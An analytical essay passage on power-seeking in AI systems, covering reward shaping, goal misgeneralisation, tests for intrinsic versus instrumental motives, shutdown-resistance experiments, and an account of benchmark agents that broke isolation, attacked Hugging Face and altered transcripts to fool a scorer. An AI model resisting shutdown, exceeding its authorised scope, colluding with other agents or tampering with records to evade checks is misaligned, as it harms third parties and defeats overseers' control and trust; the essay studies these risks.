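He then singles out the assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal and coldly works out the means to it. In pre-training, before any training on tasks, developers train a model on a huge amount of human writing. Amodei says the model picks up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", at this stage. Later training is thought to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. Developers can also teach a model how to carry out a task, instead of leaving it to derive the means,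 such as seeking power, from the goal alone.

These objections weaken the classical argument more than they weaken the argument that training leads to overuse of power-seeking. A system with many motives and untidy reasoning can still apply a habit too widely, as people do. For example, an agent that requests machines it doesn't need might have ordinary motives. The point about personas does matter for overuse, because training can only reinforce what a system already does some of the time. If a model starts out behaving like a conscientious employee, it will often ask before taking anything, and training can reinforce that habit.

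Training in how to act is a stronger answer, since it can teach the exceptions directly, but it depends on supervisors recognising unnecessary power-seeking. Copying files to an unapproved server is easy to recognise, but asking for four machines when two would do is much harder, particularly if nobody knows how long the job will take.

Amodei does accept a more moderate version of the worry. Models already behave in strange and unwanted ways for many reasons. Some of this behavior will be focused and persistent, and some of that will be destructive, so the danger does not depend on one explanation of its cause. He adds that a model might have a power-hungry personality taken from fiction, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than achieving the scheme's goal. That power-seeking would be intrinsic and would not come from over-selection, so correcting the balance of training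 tasks might not remove it.

### When rewarding a means is safe

Training can also produce overuse more directly. If the real goal is too far off for a system to reach by trial and error, developers sometimes add rewards for progress along the way, which researchers call reward shaping. If these rewards are badly chosen, overusing the means can earn the most reward, so even a perfect learner would do it.

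Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when the extra reward is safe. A developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back for returning. Over a long run of steps, each potential enters the discounted total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so the extra reward does not alter which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward, beyond simple rescaling, could make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

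In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem using the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal worth 100 points. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step. To speed up learning, a developer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns a net 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. With no discounting and no time limit, the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

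To fix this, the developer gives the states along the route potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns the bonus, but a step back now incurs an extra 3-point penalty. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, just as it did before the developer added anything. The problem arose in a 1998 experiment, quoted by Klassen, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk with a soccer robot, which might collect rewards for touching the ball instead of scoring.

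The same thing can happen with power. In the risk-free ten-period translation job, the best plan was to grow for seven or eight periods and then translate, which gave about 51 books. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per book, and a developer adds 3 points for each unit of capacity gained. Growing for seven periods and translating for three then earns about 100 points, while growing for all ten earns about 170 but produces no books.

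To make this bonus potential-based, the developer would have to take back 3 points for each unit of capacity the agent still holds at the deadline. Every plan would then get the same total adjustment, and growing for seven or eight periods would be best again. A bonus for securing machines, money or access is safe if the system has to give it back when the task is over, so developers could check for this before adding one.

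An agent that hoards capacity for the 3-point bonus is doing what it is rewarded for. The hoarding is overuse only if the agent still values the books, and training with the bonus may have led it to value capacity itself instead.

The theorem does not rule out over-selection, because over-selection can occur without any bonus for power. The agent in the room example received only the rewards of the states it reached. Potential-based shaping would not have helped it much either. Klassen notes that such shaping keeps near-best policies near-best, so always entering the room would still fall only 0.05 short of the best policy.

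Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason for caution. It proves that, for some common learning algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect on learning as starting with higher value estimates for states with higher potential. The agent then has to correct those estimates through experience. If a developer gave powerful positions a high potential and stopped training early, some of the initial bias toward them might remain.

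### Evidence from tool use

In recent experiments with language models, training over-selected a more ordinary means: calling outside tools that developers often provide, such as a web search or a program that runs code. Like a request for more machines, a tool call can be useful in many tasks and unnecessary in others, but it usually gives the model far less power.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tracked models during training on problems with checkable answers, where only a correct final answer earned reward. It estimated a generous upper limit on reasonable tool use, based on the most calls that a correct answer needed. The trained models consistently exceeded this limit, and tool use rose especially fast in smaller models. The paper attributes this to rewards that depend only on the final answer. But if extra calls carry no penalty, making them does not go against the reward the model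 trained on. The extra calls are waste by the developers' standard, but they are overuse only if the model's own goal gives it a reason to make fewer calls.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) comes closer to testing for a misapplied habit. It examined models that had learned to call a tool when a prompt contained a superficial cue, and gave them prompts with the cue but no need for the tool. Unnecessary calls rose by up to 39%. In the conditions tested, models developed this shortcut only after they had learned to use the tool reliably, so an unbalanced set of training tasks was not enough by itself to produce it.

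A strategy has to work before a system can gain anything by using it everywhere, so a developer who finds no overuse in a less capable system cannot assume that a more capable one won't overuse it. Still, a model's unnecessary searches are weak evidence about power-seeking, because tool calls come up constantly in training and a needless one does little harm.

Other experiments show that a reinforced habit can affect behavior well outside the task that produced it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When models learned to do this, they got worse on tests of broader misalignment, which did not happen with models that never learned it.

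Inoculation prompting, which presents the hacking as acceptable in the training setting, could limit this spread. Models trained this way scored about as well on the wider tests as models that had never learned to hack. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that such prompts tie the behavior to an unusual context, so the model is less likely to repeat it elsewhere. But the context had to be in the training prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained models on invented documents teaching that hacking was compatible with good behavior. The models came to express that belief, even under hostile questioning, but it did not protect them from the wider misalignment.

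### What would weaken over-selection

The first remedy is to include training tasks in which seeking power costs reward. In the room example, suppose that the agent has to pay a fixed amount to enter the room:

| Cost of entering | Never enter | Always enter | Choose perfectly | Gain from learning the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
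| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

With a penalty of 0.25 for entering, always entering is no better than never entering, and the agent can improve only by learning to tell the cases apart. Many real tasks have similar penalties, since machines cost money and requests take time. Over-selection is therefore more likely when training puts no penalty on gaining power, for instance when developers give a system unlimited computing time and score only the result.

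The size and timing of the penalty matter. If the penalty for entering were more than 1, the agent would do best never to enter, and would learn nothing about when power is useful. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns of a similar problem with tools. Strong penalties early in training may discourage a model from trying a tool often enough to find out when it helps, so it learns to avoid the tool altogether. A system trained this way would seek too little power, which is also a failure by the standard of its own goal.

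A system can learn exceptions only if something marks them. In the room example, the shutdown reward alone produced most of the improvement. In a real job, the cues might be a stated deadline, a budget, or an instruction that two machines are enough. If training tasks never mention how much time remains, the system can't learn to connect the deadline with when to stop. Feedback on individual decisions can partly make up for missing cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, a second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and rewarding the necessary ones sharply reduced unneeded calls without hurting task performance.

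The system must also be capable enough to use the cues, for instance by estimating how long a job will take. The rapid rise in tool use among smaller models fits this. But a model that began taking shortcuts only after it had mastered its tool shows that a system can become skilled at using a means before it can judge when to use it.

More capable systems may also learn the wrong exception. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out that seeking power often leads to results that people reward, so penalising it when they notice it could teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. Such a system would have learned that power-seeking is not always rewarded, but it would decide when to hold back by whether a supervisor is present.

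## Testing whether a system wants power for itself

An agent that keeps gathering machines it cannot use may be following a habit, or training may have led it to value machines for their own sake. Either cause can produce the same actions, so an investigator has to change the circumstances and see whether the behavior changes.

### The agent that collected too many keys

The clearest small-scale example comes from a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to move through mazes that contained keys and locked chests. The agent picked up any key it reached. If it reached a chest while holding a key, it used up the key to open the chest. It earned reward only for opening chests.

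The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful, and was then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. In the test mazes, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which gained it nothing and delayed its reward. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

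The agent's average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training. Some of that drop could be because the agent was less capable overall in unfamiliar mazes, so the detours are better evidence of what went wrong. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. They suggest that this was easier to learn than the intended goal because the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests. They accept that other objectives might explain what their agents did.

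In a later version of the game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the true goal, which rewards only chests, with a proxy goal that also rewards keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behavior, since every key opens a chest. With 10 keys and 3 chests, seven keys are surplus, and only an agent with the proxy goal has reason to make long detours for them. A test of whether an agent cares too much about a means therefore has to provide more of it than the agent needs.

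### What goal misgeneralisation covers

The key collector is a case of goal misgeneralization because it still moved through the mazes competently, but toward the wrong things. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for this kind of failure. The system must be able to do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, and its behavior there must fit a different goal. That goal also fitted its behavior in training, where all the feedback was correct.

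This definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. The key collector therefore meets it whether it valued keys or only had a habit of picking them up.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples is closer to power because it involves protection. An agent on a small grid gains a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but each destroy one monster. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step games. In the longer games, it often destroyed all the monsters, but it then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which had experienced periods without monsters, largely avoided this mistake.

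In another example, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down on a grid that holds up to ten trees. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing. By the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it could clear nearly every grid, it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave most of the trees standing.

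Both the key collector and the tree harvester kept using a strategy after it had stopped serving the goal. But the harvester did the opposite of hoarding. It used up the standing trees too early, though it needed them to earn future reward.

Neither agent shows that a system will overuse power in general. Keys in this game only open chests, whereas money or computing capacity helps with many goals. Both agents were also small networks trained on a single game, where nobody could resist them or be harmed. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) described the then-known examples of goal misgeneralisation as sparse, open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so these examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

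### Would a language model make the same mistake?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad accepts that a simple agent might hoard keys, but he thinks a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to. He argues that such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations. He adds that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. When he suggested the strategy to GPT-4o, it refused, explaining that only opened chests score points.

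His point about wider training has good support. Training on longer games corrected the agent that collected shields. In CoinRun, an agent had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this error.

Greater capability does not reliably make a system safer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a learned sense of which results are good. If that sense is wrong, a better model of the world helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

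GPT-4o's answer is the weakest part of the reply because, like its answer about curing cancer, it shows only that the model can explain an error, not that it would avoid making it. Shah and colleagues found a similar gap between words and actions in Gopher, an older language model. They gave it ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknowns before doing a sum. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to answer once it knew every value.

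Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to testing Thorstad's prediction. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, move through a grid toward a goal square. The model fetched the key every time a locked door blocked the way. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

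Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would take each route about half the time. Because picking up the key did not lengthen the route, this is evidence of attraction to the key more than of error. However, the model reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without the key, in 71% of runs compared with 75%.

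Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which the model might have taken as a hint that the key mattered. Thorstad's prediction was mostly right here, since the model left the useless key alone in 83% of runs when there was no door. But broad training had not removed the tendency to go after the key, and a conversation with the model about keys would not have revealed how often it did so.

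### Four explanations and four tests

Suppose an AI agent often acquires more power than its task seems to need. At least four explanations are possible:

- Calculation: the agent works out that more power will help it achieve its goal.
- Habit: something in the situation, such as the start of a job, triggers a routine that training reinforced, and the agent does not consider whether the routine will help.
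- Intrinsic valuing: the agent wants power for its own sake, as Turner's argument about training predicts.
- Persona: the agent behaves like a kind of character it absorbed from text, such as the power-hungry villain Amodei worries about.

The table shows what to expect from each when the agent understands its situation.

| Explanation | Power is useless | Gaining power costs task reward | The task is already complete | It is the last step, after which power cannot be used |
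|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Stops | Seeks power only while the benefit exceeds the cost | Stops, unless doubt about the result justifies a check | Stops |
| Habit | Continues if the usual trigger is present | Continues at first, but fades if training goes on | Continues only if the trigger is still present | Continues if the trigger is present |
| Intrinsic valuing | Continues | Gives up some reward for power, but buys less as the price rises | Continues, perhaps faster, because the task no longer competes for its time | Continues if it values holding power even briefly |
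| Persona | Continues if the character would | Depends more on how the situation is described than on the price | Continues if the character would want more | Does whatever suits the character |

"Useless" has to mean useless for anything the agent cares about. If extra machines would not help with a report but would help with a private project, an agent with such a project would have a reason to keep asking for them. The last step removes this reason if the agent knows that, when the job ends, it will lose everything it has gained and be unable to pass any of it on. A calculating agent that expects to keep the machines will still want them.

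Habit and intrinsic valuing are the hardest to tell apart, since either can make an agent continue in all four conditions. To separate them, an investigator can offer the same power by an unfamiliar route, which should attract an agent that values power but may not trigger a habit. The investigator can also leave the familiar form or button in place but disable it, which should deter an agent that values power but may still trigger the habit.

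An investigator can test whether an agent is acting out a persona by changing the description of a situation while keeping the payoffs the same. The agent might behave differently when its instructions read like a thriller than when they read like an office memo. If the facts are identical, an agent that was only calculating payoffs would have no reason to do so.

Researchers have already used the first test in the table on current models. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave language model agents seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking budget from another team. Two versions of each task permitted the shortcut, but it helped in only one of them. The paper reports that agents took the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped and about 0.5% when it did not. This fits calculation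 better than a fixed habit or a liking for the shortcut itself, though *Instrumental Choices* cautions that behavior does not reveal what an agent ultimately wants.

### Working through a case

The agent described earlier had ten hours to deliver a report on traffic accidents and kept requesting machines until the deadline passed. Two or three requests would have been best. In the invented results below, investigators run the agent on 50 jobs under each condition.

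In 46 of 50 ordinary jobs, the agent makes more than three requests for machines. The investigators then use an analysis that can run on only one machine, and say so in the instructions. Before each job, they ask the agent whether a second machine would help, and it correctly says no. It still requests machines in 44 of these jobs. The agent is therefore not requesting them to finish the report sooner, although it might want them for something else.

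In the next test, the agent earns 10 points for the report and loses 1 point for each machine request. It still requests machines in 43 jobs, and raising the penalty to 3 points only lowers this to 42. An agent that valued machines would probably request fewer at the higher penalty, unless it valued them so much that losing 3 points hardly mattered.

In the third test, the agent has delivered the report and has an hour left with the request form still open. It requests a machine in only 2 jobs. This is strong evidence that the agent doesn't value machines intrinsically, because it could collect them without giving up anything. In the last step, the agent has time either to send the finished report or to request another machine, but not both. It knows it will lose all its machines and its memory when the job ends. It requests a machine in 3 jobs.

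The pattern suggests a habit triggered by the start of a job. To check, the investigators replace the form with a colleague who offers machines by chat, and the agent accepts in only 4 jobs. They then bring back the form but tell the agent that the form no longer grants anything, and the agent still fills it in at the start of 40 jobs. Rewriting the instructions in a plainer or more dramatic style makes no difference, so a persona is unlikely to explain the behavior.

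The investigators would have reached a different conclusion if the agent had requested machines in 48 jobs after delivering the report, accepted the offers by chat, and cut back sharply when the price rose. That agent would seem to value machines. More training on jobs where extra machines are useless might correct the agent they tested, but it could teach the hypothetical one only that such jobs are a bad time to collect machines.

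Fifty jobs are enough to reveal large differences but not to rule out rare behavior. Even if the agent made no requests in 50 jobs, its true rate could be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. A system can also have more than one motive, such as habit in familiar jobs and calculation in new ones, and an average over all its jobs would hide this.

### What can mislead an investigator

Unclear instructions can make obedience look like a desire for power. An agent told to "make sure the analysis has the resources it needs" could reasonably conclude that it should request more machines. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that unclear instructions and sensitivity to wording explain much of the resistance to shutdown that an earlier experiment found in language models. An investigator should state what the agent may do and which instruction takes priority, then check whether the behavior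 persists when the instructions are worded differently.

An agent's uncertainty is harder to remove. The shield collector had trained only on games in which monsters were nearly always present, so it had little evidence that they would stay away once it had destroyed them. It may have collected extra shields in case they came back. Asking an agent beforehand what it expects, as in the invented case, helps only if the agent can answer and its answer reflects what guides its actions.

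Arghal and colleagues looked for mistaken beliefs more directly by training a second network to reconstruct the language model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a different goal. The figure is probably too high, because the reconstruction was also inaccurate and some wrong moves would fit it by chance.

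Role-play can look like a persona, which in the table means a lasting tendency that also appears under neutral instructions. A model told that it is a ruthless machine fighting for survival may seek power because it takes that to be the assignment. The investigator should therefore first remove any fictional framing from the prompt, and conclude that the agent has a persona only if the behavior remains.

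A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The last-step condition is especially likely to raise suspicion, since a job that ends with the agent losing all its machines and its memory looks artificial. An ordinary ending, such as a rental contract that expires when the report is due, would be better. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests helps a little, but as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot reveal suspicions the model does not write down.

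Comparing two versions of a task that look equally artificial reduces the problem of the agent suspecting a test, because any suspicion should affect both versions. But if suspicion makes the agent behave perfectly in both, the comparison can't show whether it wants power for itself.

### Looking for a motive inside the system

Langosco and colleagues tested mathematically whether an agent's path looks goal-directed. They compared how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing one of many possible goals with how likely it would be if the agent were following one of many possible fixed rules that link what it sees to what it does. If the first probability is higher, the path looks goal-directed.

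They tried this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that it was goal-directed. When a path wandered mostly at random and followed a memorised route only if it happened to cross it, the figure was about 7%. The method could therefore help distinguish some habits from goal pursuit. It is less useful for distinguishing means from ends, because an agent that wants keys in order to open chests may take the same path as one that wants the keys themselves. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

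Different parts of a single system may value different things. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how promising each situation was. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's preference, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it ran straight through all 114 times it got there. Similarly, a signal inside a network that rises when the system has more power would not prove that the system acts to gain power.

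*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes a detector that distinguishes the two kinds of self-preservation. The paper uses simulated agents on a small grid with a goal square and a shutdown trap. One type of agent maximises the time it stays alive, while the other maximises its task reward and survives only to earn that reward. The detector told the two types apart with 100% accuracy, compared with about 72% for an autoencoder, a standard kind of network for finding patterns in data.

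This was far easier than judging a trained system, because the researchers had built each type of agent with a single known motive. A trained system may have several motives, and nobody knows them in advance. A harder test would be to train some language models to value a particular resource for its own sake and others to use it only as a means, then check whether the detector could tell them apart in new tasks.

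## Weighing the evidence from current models

In a 2023 review, Hadshar found strong conceptual arguments that AI systems would seek power, but no convincing example of one doing so in the real world. Examples are now plentiful, and in most of them the models overreached by taking access that nobody had given them. Evidence of overuse is much more limited. To show it, an investigator has to know what the extra access was worth to the model, and few published accounts cover this.

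A test or incident suggests overuse only if the model would have done as well at its assigned task without the extra power, had reason to know this, and had the goal of succeeding at that task. Nobody can confirm a model's goal from its behavior alone.

### Tests of what models write

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks, tests for six kinds of reasoning in a language model's answers: avoiding being switched off, breaking into computers, copying itself, concealing behavior that people would object to, pretending to be aligned for tactical reasons, and deceiving people. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and answers that score at least 0.5 count as instrumental.

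*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, on these tasks at 16 stages of its training. The model's developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, for instance by running code the model wrote. If reinforcement learning made models more inclined to seek power, this last stage should have raised the rate.

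| Stage of training | Answers counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first, then fell below its starting point. Between the first stage and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on 3. The average score fell less sharply, from 0.30 to 0.22. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for this fall, but all are below 0.05. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after the example-answer stage to 22.4% at the end.

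Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the tasks explained the pattern, since 41 of the 76 tasks describe the situation in openly harmful terms. Wording accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores, and the fall remained after they controlled for it.

The choice of judge is a bigger problem. The main judge was GPT-4o, and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with it on 69% of answers on average, 55% at the peak and 88% for the final model. But a judge that never classified any answer as instrumental would have agreed with GPT-4o almost as often (68% on average, 54% at the peak and 88% for the final model). The agreement figures therefore do little to confirm the rise and fall in instrumental answers, which could depend on how GPT-4o classifies answers.

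The researchers also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. If the model's reasoning grew longer later in training, more of its answers would have been cut off before it settled on a plan, which could have lowered the rate.

Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence against the argument that training over-selects power-seeking. That argument is about training tasks where gaining power usually helps, but a model solving a maths problem has no machines, money or access to gain. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may simply narrow a model's behavior to the reasoning that the checking program rewards. The result may also depend on the checking program being hard to fool, since the models in *Shallow Beliefs* that learned to exploit flaws in scoring did worse on broader tests of misalignment.

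InstrumentalEval can't detect overuse, because the model never gains any power, so it never has to decide whether gaining more is worthwhile. Hadshar raised a related objection to a 2022 study in which language models' answers indicated that they were willing to seek resources and power. A model might give such answers only because its training text contains similar passages.

Tests in which models act are more informative. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* rarely took a permitted shortcut unless it helped with the task, so they showed little overuse. In the clearest case of overuse in a controlled test of a language model, Arghal and colleagues' model sometimes picked up a useless key in a grid game, but holding such a key is hardly a form of power.

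### The dispute over shutdown

The best-known experiments on whether models resist shutdown come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes them, Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of questions. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a question would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate.

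A model that had shut down could not answer the remaining questions, so staying in operation helped with the task and the experiments show no overuse. Whether they show overreach depends on what the models had reason to think was allowed. A model that has to answer every question and then learns that a script is about to stop it could treat the script as one more obstacle. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied to Palisade that ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the same explanation.

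This reply weakens the case that the models valued their own survival, but it doesn't remove the practical concern. People often give incomplete instructions, and a system that accepts shutdown only when told explicitly that shutdown takes priority could still be hard to stop. A better test of whether a model values survival would try to shut it down after it had answered the last question, when staying on could no longer improve its score.

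*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people may use such results to support:

- Some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations.
- Unless people intervene substantially, some leading future systems will do so too.
- Unless people intervene substantially, some of those systems will resist even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe.

Palisade's experiments bear directly on only the first claim. The paper adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts similar behavior from many different agents. All the models had a reason to stay in operation, so resistance should have been common if that reason were enough to produce it. Something else must have outweighed that reason in most of them, perhaps training to follow instructions.

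### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well models can break into software. Each agent had to enter a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions warned that using any other route would count as a failure. The benchmark's developers did not intend any target to be impossible to enter through its specified weakness, but they estimate that 30% to 40% are.

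Agents that were stuck, usually on impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data there.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended for release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

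The attack was clearly overreach, and many of the agents recognised this. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that had decided the attack was an intended part of their task, and found none in the transcripts they searched.

#### What the agents wanted

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Few thought this was enough. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They hoped to find details of the scorer at Hugging Face so they could fool it.

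Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could receive several labels:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
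| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail. They estimate that the main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60% of the agents and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

The agents' attempts to hide what they had done fit this motive. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the tampering was meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The researchers also found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks, but little about hiding from humans.

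#### Whether the access helped

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected. An agent could have earned a perfect score without the attack by submitting the flag it already had.

But whether this was overuse depends on what the agents knew. Suppose an agent thought its flag had only a 10% chance of passing. It could spend two days looking for a way to fool the scorer and still submit the same flag at the end, so the search would seem to carry little risk. An agent with an impossible task also had no legitimate way to raise its score in that time. For a system that cares only about passing, gaining power is most attractive in this kind of situation, because using the power it already has seems to offer so little.

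The agents could not easily discover their mistake either. An agent stopped running once it submitted its work, so it had no simple way to tell the others whether its flag had passed.

The search turned out to be risky. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack, probably before they could submit anything. Like the agent that was still requesting machines when its deadline passed, they had a great deal of access and no result. But Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended these runs unexpectedly, and they did not see the agents discuss a shared cut-off. If the agents had no warning, the lost work was bad luck and not a sign of overuse.

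#### Signs for and against overuse

The strongest sign of overuse is Wijk and colleagues' finding that agents often lacked a clear account of how the attack would help them and acted on a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. One of the main coordinators reasoned that other agents' records might contain new ideas even if all those agents had failed, and that it had a large budget to spend. Two thirds of the labelled agents also showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, which suggests they were gathering access before they had a use for it.

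Even a vague hope can justify a search when the alternative is failing the task. This is gwern's defence of keeping a reserve without knowing what it will be for. Since 97 of the 100 agents also aimed to get something from the scorer, the labels don't identify a group that sought access for its own sake.

Some agents gave up power-seeking when it stopped looking useful. One coordinator sent other agents to find out whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the practice targets. They found no connection, and the coordinator seemed to stop pursuing the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

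Another agent had prepared a risky experiment that might have revealed more about the scorer. It estimated that the experiment could help in less than 5% of cases and had more than a 10% chance of ruining its own task. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting its work. Bostrom's paperclip agent would have to make the same comparison before each further check.

By July 13, the agents also had administrator access to the internal service through which OpenAI's agents obtained software. This might have helped with a plan to swap the practice targets for easier ones, but Wijk and colleagues do not know whether or how the agents used it. An agent that gained this access and never tried to use it would be a better candidate for overuse of power-seeking than one that searched Hugging Face for clues.

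#### Agents that worked for the group

The case is hard to classify, partly because many agents did not act only for their own score. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. One agent still had a very large budget but agreed to end its run after other agents pressed it to, reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero.

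Some of these sacrifices were mistakes if each agent's goal was to pass its own task, but they could make sense if the goal was for the group to succeed. That goal could also explain why an agent would gather access it had no use for itself. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain the behavior. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

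The group did not reach its goal either, as the agents never found a general way around the scorer during the period the researchers examined. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. A group can therefore overuse power-seeking even if each member has a sensible reason to do its assigned part, but the published evidence is not enough to show that this group did.

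Some agents also seem to have joined the attack because others had. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's systems. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its "peers" were taking part. None of the four explanations discussed earlier (calculation, habit, intrinsic valuing and persona) quite fits an agent that seeks power because others are doing so.

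Ethical concerns seldom stopped the agents. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its access. A third agent, which was probably involved in the attack, vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. In Carlsmith's terms, the agents had some inhibition, but usually too little to make the attack look worse than failing the task. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people outside the group, but none in which it did.

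### Gemini agents with an impossible task

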